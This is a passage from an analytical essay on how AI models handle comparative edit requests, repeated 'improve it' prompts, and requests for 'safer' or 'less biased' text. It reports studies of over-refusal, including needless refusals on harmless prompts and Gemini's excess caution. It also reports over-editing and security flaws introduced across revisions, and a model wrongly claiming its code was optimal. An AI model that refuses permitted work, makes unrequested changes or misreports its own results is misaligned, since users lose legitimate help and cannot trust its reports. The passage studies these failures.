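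A humorous edit can be more offensive than a dry answer without being offensive, just as one person can be taller than another without being tall. The prompts also asked for the maximum of each quality, which a user who types "make it funnier" doesn't do. The instructions told the human judges to call a change unexpected if it made the text insulting, which partly determined their verdict on "offensive".

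The comparison of meanings did help find side effects, though. For pairs chosen this way, the unexpected quality increased in 71% of Mistral's edits and 86% of Llama's, compared with 44% and 43% for pairs chosen only because people found them unexpected.

Whether such a side effect is needless depends on the case. One of the questions asked why companies may use cheap prison labour, and a funny answer to that would be hard to write without offending anyone. When the researchers asked for articles instead of edits, Llama's "enthusiastic" ones were more dishonest than its plain ones in 97 of 100 comparisons. A writer can be enthusiastic about a telescope without exaggerating the discoveries made with it, so that dishonesty was needless. Requests for "less biased" text can alter claims in a similar way, as a later section explains.

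### Whether users want more than they asked for

Users may welcome improvements they didn't ask for. A tenant who asks for a shorter email might be pleased if the model also corrects her spelling, and a programmer might like an extra check. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone, even though they felt the essays were less in their own voice.

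That result gives the reply some support, but each participant wrote only one essay and had no alternative to compare it with. Users also can't be dissatisfied with a change they haven't noticed. If the model moved the repair deadline from Friday to Monday, the tenant might be happy with her email until nobody came to do the repair on Friday.

Other evidence suggests that people value features a model would remove. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited text that a model had written, and often added non-standard spelling, punctuation and grammar. These edits increased the text's similarity to their own writing more than its similarity to other people's. But the study was about editing for personal style, so it doesn't show that people would do the same to an email they just want to send. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study said which repair was easier to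 review and more faithful, but not which one they would rather have, so their judgements don't settle the matter either.

A better experiment would use people's own texts and requests. Each person would get two versions in random order, one with only the necessary changes and one with wider improvements, with every change marked. They would choose which version to use, and could also accept or reject each change separately. If people kept most of the unnecessary changes, models should preserve less than the implied instruction suggests. The answer might differ by type of change. For example, people might keep corrected spellings but restore their own greetings.

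Until someone runs such an experiment, preserving the rest is the better default, because changing too little is easier to correct than changing too much. If the model leaves the tenant's spelling mistakes in, she can see them and ask for another edit. But if it changes too much, she has to compare the two versions line by line to find out what changed, which is probably more work than she expected when she asked for a shorter email.

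## What happens when the request is repeated

A user can easily ask for another edit, but the baseline may have changed by then. Suppose the tenant types "make it more concise", gets back a 168-word email and types the same thing again. The usual default is to compare against the current version, so the 168-word email becomes the new baseline, and the baseline changes again with every further request.

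### The arithmetic of repeated edits

If a model cuts 30% of the latest draft each time, the length after n requests is

length = 240 × 0.7ⁿ

After five requests, the email is down to about 40 words, although the model handled the fifth request the same way as the first.

The table compares this with two other rules. One removes 72 words each time, which is 30% of the original email. The other each time removes 30% of the words the email still has above 90, again assuming that cutting it below 90 words would lose something essential.

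| Requests so far | 30% off the latest draft | 72 words off each time | 30% of the spare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 | 168 | 168 | 195 |
| 2 | 118 | 96 | 164 |
| 3 | 82 | 24 | 141 |
| 4 | 58 | impossible | 126 |
| 5 | 40 | impossible | 115 |

The first two rules go below 90 words at the third request. The last rule never does, but its cuts shrink from 45 words to 11. If the tenant wouldn't bother to ask for a cut of fewer than 25 words, the third cut, of 22, is already too small for her.

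Proportional edits don't cancel out. If a tenant asks a model to shorten her 240-word draft, a 30% cut leaves 168 words. If she finds that too short and asks for "a bit longer", adding 30% gives 218 words, not 240, and the added words may not be hers. It would be better to restore some of what the model cut, which is possible only if the original is still in the conversation. Her two requests suggest she wants between 168 and 240 words.

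### What a second request can mean

The tenant may type "more concise" again because the first change was too small, and she still wants the length she originally had in mind. She may instead like the result and want another step of about the same size, which would make the 168-word rewrite the baseline. Or something other than length may now bother her. Perhaps the email still takes three sentences to get to the boiler, and "more concise" is the nearest description she can think of.

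The surrounding conversation often helps to separate these readings, though none of the cues in the table is conclusive.

| Cue | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| She writes "still too long" | The first change was too small, and she has a limit in mind |
| The first rewrite removed only a few words | The first change was too small |
| She writes "good, now even shorter" | She wants another step |
| She edits the rewrite herself and pastes it back | She wants another step, starting from her edited version |
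| The first rewrite was a large cut, and she repeats her request word for word | She may be after something else |
| She quotes one sentence or gives a new reason | She is after something else, probably in that sentence |

A second request is also evidence about what the first one meant. In the earlier calculation with only the current draft pasted, the chance that she meant that draft was 77%, compared with 15% for the usual length (120 words) and 4% for the web form's limit (150 words). A 168-word rewrite satisfies only the first of these baselines. Suppose she would ask again 20% of the time if the rewrite had met her baseline and 90% if it hadn't. After a second request, the chance that she meant the current draft falls to 46%, while the usual length rises to 41% and the limit to 10%. These numbers are made up, but they show that a model shouldn't just repeat its first edit on a shorter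 text, because it may have had the wrong baseline from the start.

### Twelve turns of "improve it"

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested repeated requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 50 tasks in each of three areas: scientific ideas, Python code and hard mathematics problems. After the model's first answer to a task, a script sent the same instruction 11 more times.

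The vague instructions were to improve the answer, make it better or refine it. The specific ones asked for more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and mathematics that was more detailed or used another method. The paper words the vague prompts differently in its main text ("This code can be better") and its appendix ("This code is good"). The difference could matter, because only the first wording implies that something is wrong with the code.

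To measure change, the researchers converted the answer at each turn t into a list of numbers, V(t), that represents its meaning. With cos for cosine similarity, their measures are

drift(t) = 1 − cos(V(1), V(t))

volatility(t) = 1 − cos(V(t−1), V(t))

growth(t) = size(t) / size(1)

Size is the number of words, or lines for code. Drift is measured from the first answer and volatility from the previous one, so a series of modest changes can add up to a large drift.

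When Claude was repeatedly told to make an idea "more novel and surprising", its ideas changed by a little over 0.2 at each turn and ended 0.73 away from where they began. In one run, the first idea was a swarm of small sensors that would map ocean currents. By the third turn it had become a mind made of quantum-entangled organisms, and by the twelfth the idea was that the ocean is the universe's unfinished autobiography. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the originality of the first three versions at 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, and their feasibility at 5, 2 and 1. Neither score changed after that.

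The instruction in that run named a specific property, so being specific doesn't prevent overshoot when the baseline keeps moving, but it does affect how the answers change. When the instruction was to make ideas more practical, Claude's scores for clarity and feasibility were nearly perfect by the eighth turn.

For code, the first answer was usually the best. In the runs where later prompts asked for speed, Claude's first answer passed the tests on 90% of tasks. Pass rates for the stronger models then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original number of lines, and GPT-OSS-20B's grew to 34 times.

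In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose over 12 turns from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. Asking for more detail worked best, with final success rates of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama. Llama's lead is surprising for such a small model on problems this hard, so the grading, done by a Gemini model with access to the correct answers, may have been too lenient.

Even in mathematics, more turns could lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On one problem, Claude found the right answer at the third turn and kept it until the sixth. It then went back to its original wrong answer and repeated it until the end.

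### What the models could not see

After the first turn, the models in this study received only their own previous answer and the instruction to change it, without the original task or any earlier version. Javaji and colleagues designed the study this way to test how well models improve an answer without a reminder of the task, but it removes the original baseline. The study therefore can't show whether a model would use the latest draft or the original as its baseline if it had both.

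Some of the decline may come from missing information, because the model saw only the latest version each time. The first prompt for ideas set a limit of 200 words, but later prompts didn't repeat it, so Llama had no way of knowing about the limit when its answers grew to 16 times their original length. The tests for code also checked requirements that the model could no longer read. The results apply best to automated systems that pass along only the latest version, or to a user who pastes a draft into a new chat each time. In an ordinary chat, the model can still read the tenant's original email.

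In an informal test in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct program for a small number puzzle, and a programmer then typed "write better code" four times in the same conversation. The new versions ran about 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 100 times as fast as the original, though the second of these needed repairs before it would run. By the end, the model had also added performance monitoring and a formatted results table, which the puzzle hardly needed, even though the original request was still in the conversation. This was a single conversation with a model that is now old, but it also shows a risk in stopping at the first setback, since the largest gain came right after a version that was slower than the one before it.

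Keeping every earlier attempt in the context can also do harm. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that errors in earlier attempts can bias later ones. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it refined its answers, while majority voting among independent answers steadily improved accuracy. A sensible compromise may be to keep the original text, the user's requests and the latest draft, and leave out drafts known to be wrong.

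Standing instructions can also limit length in later turns. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a data-checking program and then enhance it, in 160 two-turn sessions. Some sessions began with instructions that included "Write the minimum code that works", and others with two examples of short code. Both kinds of prompt kept the first version short. When the model was asked to enhance the program, the code grew much more in the sessions with examples alone than in those with instructions.

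### Repeated improvement and security

Mistakes are harder to find in longer code, and some of them let attackers in. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs in which neither software tools nor expert reviewers had found any security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four types of request, with each revision used as the input for the next. The table shows how many distinct vulnerabilities the researchers found.

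| Type of request | Example | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | "Make this code run faster" | 124 | 37 |
| Features | "adding support for concurrent user sessions" | 158 | 29 |
| Security | "Make this code more secure against attacks" | 38 | 7 |
| General improvement | "Make this code better" | 67 | 14 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds. In one series of general requests, GPT-4o began by simplifying how a program built its database queries. This removed the safeguard that keeps a user's input separate from the commands, and by the tenth round the program had several flaws that let an attacker insert commands.

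The study's best-known figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but its baseline is unclear. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage rise can't be calculated from zero, so the comparison is presumably with an early round. The counts in the table are easier to interpret. The counts for new features partly reflect the request itself, since adding features to a program creates more opportunities for errors.

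The requests for more security are the most informative because reviewers had already found nothing to fix in the code. Only 27% of those rounds made the code more secure overall, and most of these were among the first three. GPT-4o often added extra layers of encryption or checking and made mistakes in combining them. The next section covers what "more secure" or "safer" should mean in such a case.

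### Newer models and a fixed baseline

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the series had more vulnerabilities than the original program. The figure was 44.5% for vague requests and 28.6% for requests to improve security.

A later test of three newer models counted only serious vulnerabilities. With GPT-5-Nano, 10.5% of series ended worse than they began, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's figure includes minor flaws, so it isn't clear how much the models improved.

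The study also shows why the choice of baseline matters in testing. Of GPT-5-Nano's revisions, 96.9% had no more serious vulnerabilities than the version just before. A reviewer who made only this comparison would see little to worry about, yet about one series in ten ended worse than the original.

Checking every revision with a security scanner didn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues rejected any revision in which the scanner found a new flaw, the share of series with more hidden security problems, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. In one case, a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted a function that checked users' input, and the scanner didn't detect the loss. A system that also listed such safeguards and required every revision to keep them brought the share down to 2.1%. This requirement made explicit the request's implied instruction to preserve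 the rest of the code.

Repeated revision does better when each round starts from a known fault. Agyekum and Santos (2026) adapted Shukla and colleagues' design to the files that set up cloud computing services in *Does Fixing Break Security?*. They tested older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, but after each round they gave the models a list of the checks their files had failed. The average pass rate rose from 73% to 83.4% after four rounds and slipped to 82.6% after the fifth.

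In 13.8% of the 5,968 series, at least one check that had passed later failed. Most of these cases were ambiguous, because one check can cover several parts of a file. Clear failures occurred in 3.3% of the series. So the repairs did far more good than harm, probably because the models had specific faults to fix and the process ended once every check had passed. A request to "make it better" does not identify a fault or set a stopping point.

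### When the model should stop

Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds without human review, and Agyekum and Santos also recommend stopping after the third. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but this one would have cut off the late gains in mathematics and allowed two rounds too many for the ocean idea.

Another option is to stop when the text hardly changes any more. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) recommends this for scientific writing, where the changes quickly became small over repeated revisions. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) similarly found little gain from having a model revise its answers to test questions more than once. But small changes show only that the text has settled. According to *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, it settles into a style that the model tends toward, which may not be what the user wanted.

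Hammar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, instead score each draft to decide whether to accept it or continue. They work out the conditions under which the best policy is to stop once the score passes a threshold. The approach suits code that has tests. For the tenant's email, the score would have to cover the facts and tone as well as the length.

Models also differ in how readily they stop on their own. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions and declare when no more changes were needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that declaration in every run, and Opus usually made it within three rounds. GPT-4o made it in 11% of runs, and one run that Stroganov let continue past the usual limit of 20 rounds reached 101. Grok 4 tended to stop when it had no assigned goal, but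 not when the task was to create a "better" version of itself.

A model that is willing to stop revising may still stop at the wrong time. In a second part of the programmer's test, where the instructions asked for speed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually replied that its method was as fast as theoretically possible. But the program still had an error in how it added up digits, which an earlier revision had introduced.

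For a comparative request, a better rule combines two quantities from earlier sections. Let L be the highest level of the property that the text can reach without losing something the user needs, and let d again be the smallest change worth asking for. The model should stop when

L − m(now) < d

The tenant's email must be at least 90 words, so L is −90. If d is 25 and the email has been cut to 110 words, L − m(now) is −90 − (−110) = 20. This is less than d, so no worthwhile cut is left. The same rule applies to properties with an endpoint. If a text is already completely neutral, L − m(now) is zero, so it can't be made more neutral.

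The model can only estimate L and d, and a repeated request is evidence that its estimates are wrong. When it stops revising, it should therefore explain what prevents further changes, not just return the same text. Once the email is down to 110 words, the model could tell the tenant that a much shorter one would have to leave out the deadline or the dates of the breakdowns. If she had the 150-word limit in mind, she will realise that she can stop asking. If an earlier version was better than the latest, the model should offer to go back to it.

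## Requests for "safer" and "less biased"

A model can check whether the tenant's email is too short to cut further by counting the words and confirming that the deadline is still there. It can't check "safer" or "less biased" with a word count. Each term covers several properties, and people who agree on which of two texts is shorter may disagree about which is less biased. A user can also ask a model to remove a danger or bias that isn't there.

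### Safer for whom, and from what

Suppose a father shares a recipe for peanut butter oat bars and asks a model to "make this safer for my son, he's allergic to peanuts". He has specified who the bars should be safer for and which harm worries him. If he had typed only "make this safer", the model might have added advice about choking or hot baking tins.

Safety therefore needs more than one measurement. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risks of different harms. One recipe is clearly safer than another if

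rᵢ(new) ≤ rᵢ(old) for every harm i, and rᵢ(new) < rᵢ(old) for at least one

Replacing the peanut butter with almond butter doesn't meet this condition, because it removes one allergen and adds another. To compare the two recipes, someone has to decide how much each risk matters:

total risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The weights, w, depend on who will eat the bars. The almond version is much safer for the son if he is allergic only to peanuts, but much more dangerous for a classmate who is allergic only to almonds.

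The size of the change matters too. Halving the peanut butter makes the bars literally safer, but even a small amount of peanut can cause a serious reaction. "Completely safe" sounds as natural as "completely dry" because both scales have an endpoint. The father wants the bars to be completely safe with respect to peanuts, but he hasn't asked for that in every other respect.

| Change to the recipe | Judgement |
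|---|---|
| Use half the peanut butter | Not enough, because the bars still contain peanut |
| Use almond butter | Risky unless the father knows his son can eat almonds |
| Use sunflower seed butter | Suitable if the son can eat it and the label rules out peanut traces |
| Check the chocolate chips for peanut traces | Worth adding |
| Leave out the egg | Needless if the son already eats eggs |

Mistakes in the two directions also have very different costs. If p is the chance that a precaution prevents a reaction, H is the harm of a reaction and c is the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when

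p × H > c

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the chocolate chips would cause a reaction, and the father considers a reaction 50,000 times as bad as buying another brand. Then p × H is 50 times as bad as switching brands. These numbers are made up, but they show why a model should lean towards caution here but not for "more concise". The rule still doesn't justify every precaution. If the son eats eggs every week, p is close to zero for the egg, and removing it would only spoil the bars.

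### When the text has no fault to remove

"Less biased" can presuppose that a text is biased. If the draft is already completely neutral, no rewrite can be less biased. The father's request has the same problem if his recipe never contained any trace of peanuts.

Suppose a user pastes in a news summary about a council's 7 to 4 vote to close a shopping street to cars. The summary accurately reports the vote, two arguments from each side and a traffic count in plain language. The user types "this is biased, make it less biased".

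She may have noticed a problem the model missed, such as a misleading choice of traffic count. She may think equal space is unfair because most residents support the closure. Or she may dislike seeing the other side's arguments. If the model deletes those arguments, she may be satisfied, but the summary will become one-sided. An opponent of the closure could make the same request and get the opposite summary, and both users would believe the model had removed bias.

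Her complaint is still evidence. Suppose 20% of such summaries have a real slant, and readers complain about 60% of the slanted ones and 30% of the balanced ones. The chance that a summary is slanted, given a complaint, is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 33%

On these made-up figures, the complaint raises the probability of a slant but leaves it below 50%. Complaints are stronger evidence when people on opposing sides perceive the same slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics.

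A sensible response to the complaint is to check the summary's facts, wording and omissions, and correct any faults. If the model finds none, it should say so and offer specific changes, such as adding a survey of residents. Inventing a fault would lead to over-editing. This approach depends on whether the model can recognise bias, which older models did poorly.

### How models applied Wikipedia's neutrality rule

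Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors, among other things, not to state opinions as facts. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could apply the policy, using passages that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased and the editors' corrected versions.

Three models first classified passages as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. The models correctly classified 63% of the biased passages but only 53% of the neutral ones. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of passages biased, so it would have agreed with most complaints of bias, justified or not.

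The models seemed to rely on strong adjectives and similar cues. They marked one passage as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the passage was only reporting what an advertisement had called Barack Obama.

The researchers then gave 200 biased passages to GPT-4 and asked it to make them neutral. In some prompts they asked it to explain what was wrong before editing, and in some they told it to change only what was necessary. The table compares the words GPT-4 removed with those the editors removed, ignoring common words such as "the".

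| Prompt | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
|---|---|---|
| Edit directly | 77% | 37% |
| Edit directly, only what is necessary | 67% | 47% |
| Explain the fault, then edit | 89% | 29% |
| Explain the fault, then edit only what is necessary | 82% | 36% |

Across all four prompts, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs. It added an average of 8.0 words per passage and removed 5.8, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. When asked for only necessary changes, GPT-4 made fewer edits, closer to the number the editors made, but it also missed more of the words they had removed.

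Some of GPT-4's additions were no more neutral than the original. An editor removed "noted" from a description of the photographer Mathew Brady, while one of GPT-4's versions called him "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". The editors weren't always right either. One changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to "treats", which sounds more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat", which is arguably closer to Wikipedia's policy.

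When 147 people compared the two sets of edits without knowing who had made them, they judged GPT-4's more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found its versions more fluent, which may have influenced their judgement. They were ordinary readers rather than Wikipedia editors, so this suggests that readers and editors have different ideas of a good correction.

The models in this study are several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. But the choice of reference point still matters for newer models. The study used the judgement of a community's own editors, which isn't available for most texts.

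### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

More recent measurements by two AI companies use other reference points. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased, on five kinds of fault:

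- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The first two faults matter most when a question contains a doubtful presupposition. The test includes the question of why so many young women are "brainwashed" to believe that children are a curse. A model amplifies the user's slant if it accepts this premise and dismisses the user if it mocks it. A good answer has to question the premise without doing either. The same applies when a user asks a model to make an already balanced text "less biased", because the request presupposes that the text is biased.

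OpenAI developed and checked its bias scoring using reference answers it wrote to illustrate the Model Spec, its own rules for model behaviour. The scoring therefore compares models with a standard that the company wrote. Even the reference answers score above zero for bias, so the test has no example of a perfectly neutral text. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and that strongly charged liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones.

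Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead compares a model's own answers with each other. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test also records refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing views.

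Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't exact because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports safety tests, gives 98.3% for the sister model Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

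Comparing a model's answers to opposing sides of an issue avoids having to define the perfect neutral answer, but a model that gives both sides equally poor answers can still score well. Graders can also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, two equally strong answers would be misleading.

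Applied to the street summary, the four reference points would lead to different checks.

| Reference point | Check on the summary |
|---|---|
| Edits by experienced editors (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Would an editor remove any of its words? |
| A company's written rules (OpenAI) | Does it leave out a side or state an opinion as its own? |
| The answer to the opposite request (Anthropic) | Would supporters and opponents of the closure get equally good help? |
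| Readers' impressions (the Stanford study) | Do readers on both sides perceive a slant? |

Governments may propose another standard. President Trump's "woke AI" order requires chatbots from companies that do business with the US government to be free from political bias. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order's definition of bias leans toward supporting the government's own positions on contentious issues, including diversity programmes. Someone who disagrees with those positions is unlikely to accept them as neutral. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

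### "Less harmful" as a training goal

Developers also use comparative requests when they train models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic model to be less harmful by having a model judge answers against a short list of written principles. Each of the method's two stages illustrates a different problem with comparatives.

In the first stage, a model answered a prompt that people or another model had written to provoke a harmful reply. It was then asked to identify how its answer was harmful and rewrite it to remove the harm. This request presupposes that the answer was harmful. With these prompts that was usually true, but the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm. Further rewrites continued to score as less harmful, but also as less helpful.

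In the second stage, a model was given two answers and a question such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Each answer was the explicit baseline for the other. Bai and colleagues used the model's choices to train a scoring model, then trained the assistant to get high scores.

A comparison of this kind gives a direction but no stopping point. After too much training, the assistant could become overly harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, it correctly said no, then reassured the user of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

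Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusing or overreacting, and used 16 principles rather than one. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, it tended to give one answer a probability near 100% and the other near 0%, so they restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The standard formula for converting preferences into scores shows why this could help. If p is the probability that answer A is less harmful than answer B, then

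score(A) − score(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 99% implies a gap of about 4.6, while 60% implies a gap of 0.4. The limit keeps the direction of the preference but prevents the scoring model from scoring one answer far above the other. Bai and colleagues found that without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They judged most of these remedies by looking at the answers, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

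In their earlier work, they asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, with no other criterion, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, much like the one-word email "Boiler!" that satisfies "more concise". In the 2022 tests, they told workers to prefer the more thoughtful answer when two were equally harmless.

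### Why refusing more is not the same as being safer

If refusing harmless requests made a model safer, it might be an acceptable price. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this with 21 models that anyone can download. They measured two rates:

needless refusal = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how it handled harmful ones (correlation −0.03). The table gives results for some of the smaller models on one set of prompts.

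| Model | Needless refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures. The choice of judge substantially changed the measured rates of unsafe answers, but the rates of needless refusal were stable.

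Needless refusals can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

Some newer models almost never refuse harmless requests in general tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when developers used it without standing instructions, and 0.34% in the company's chat app. But a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse often on one subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Both models are older than Fable 5.1, and these rates come from only 12 prompts, repeated five times each.

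A developer may also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A separate program detected them and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. As with the chocolate chips, a small p can justify a precaution if H is large enough. A more precise detector later cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, though it still blocks professional research that could also help someone make a weapon.

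Fable 5's own refusal rate in the general test was just 0.01% without standing instructions, presumably because the test didn't count queries that the separate program diverted. A measure of needless refusal can therefore miss much of what users experience. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

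### Google's correction to Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini app's ability to generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported public anger over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for the product, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

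Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people. Raghavan gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of someone walking a dog without specifying ethnicity, and who may well want some variety. But the adjustment didn't allow for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those about a particular historical group. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some ordinary requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

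The adjustment resembles a comparative request from the developer, like "make the images more varied". Its baseline was presumably the narrow range of people that Gemini would otherwise have shown. That baseline makes sense when a user asks for a dog walker, because the request leaves the person's appearance open. But history limits how soldiers in a specific army could have looked, so the lack of variety there isn't a fault, and correcting it made the images less accurate.

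Unlike the tenant, these users never asked for the change. They asked for a picture, and Google's general aim affected the result. The aim was reasonable, but Gemini needed to check whether each request allowed for it.

### The user's standard or an independent one

One view is that a model should interpret "safer" and "less biased" by the user's own standard. The user knows what the text is for, and a campaign leaflet doesn't have to be as balanced as a news report. People don't agree on a definition of political bias, so a company that applies its own replaces the user's judgement with another disputable one. Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

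But other people may rely on the result. The council summary's readers will expect a fair account, and they can't see the request that produced it. The father's son depends on the recipe even though he never typed anything, so if his father considers a little peanut butter safe enough, the model shouldn't adopt that standard. Asking for a one-sided text is also different from asking for one under the name of "less biased". A user can openly request the first, and a model can write it without treating it as neutral.

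An independent standard has the advantage of being stable. Supporters and opponents of the street closure would get the same corrections to the same summary, and repeated requests wouldn't keep moving the summary towards the view of whoever was asking. The standard can also include harms the user hasn't thought of, such as traces of peanut in chocolate.

But someone has to choose that standard, and a bad choice affects every user at once. Part of the problem with Google's adjustment to Gemini was that it applied regardless of what each user wanted. A general standard of safety can also be wrong for a particular person. A recipe without nuts, eggs or milk might suit a school canteen, but it needlessly restricts a boy who is allergic only to peanuts.

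A better approach is to let the user decide the goals and preferences behind the request, but not the facts. The father can decide who the recipe is for, which harms matter most and how much inconvenience he will accept, but not whether an ingredient contains peanuts. The reader of the summary can choose its tone and length, but not the result of the vote. OpenAI similarly says that ChatGPT's personal settings change how the model communicates facts, but not the facts themselves.

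The division doesn't settle exactly how much space each side of the street dispute should get, because no fact determines that. Equal space and space in proportion to public support are both defensible, and a model can choose either, provided it tells the user which one it used. She can then object to that choice directly, which is more useful than asking again for a "less biased" summary.

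## When to assume, when to ask and what to tell the user

Instead of telling a user afterwards which standard it chose for "less biased", a model could ask her before it starts. The same choice comes up with the tenant's "make it more concise", where the model could respond in at least four ways:

- shorten the current draft, which is the likeliest baseline, and return it without comment
- shorten it and say in a sentence what it assumed
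- return two versions, such as a light trim and a much shorter email
- ask what length she wants before changing anything

Asking a question always takes some of the user's time, even in the many cases where the model would have guessed the baseline correctly and a silent edit would have taken the least time.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is a precaution, so the model should ask when p × H > c, where p is the chance that the baseline is wrong, H is the harm from acting on a wrong one and c is the burden of the question. The peanut recipe meets this condition.

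Suppose the probability p of a badly judged edit is 20%, and such an edit would lose the tenant 5 minutes. Editing without asking would then lose her 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute on average. A question would take 2 minutes of her time, counting the interruption, so the model should edit the email without asking.

Suppose a company's administrator tells an AI agent to "keep the logs for less time" on a server that customers are using. She has just been discussing another server, which keeps its logs for 30 days, so the agent thinks she probably wants fewer than 30 days here too. But there is a 20% chance that she only means fewer than the current 90. If so, acting on the guess would delete weeks of logs that the company needs, and staff would spend 50 minutes recovering what they could from other systems. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, so the agent should ask first.

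Dividing c by H gives the chance of error at which a question starts to pay for itself.

| Task | Cost of an error | Expected loss at 20% | Ask if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the email | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Changing the server | 50 | 10 | 4% |

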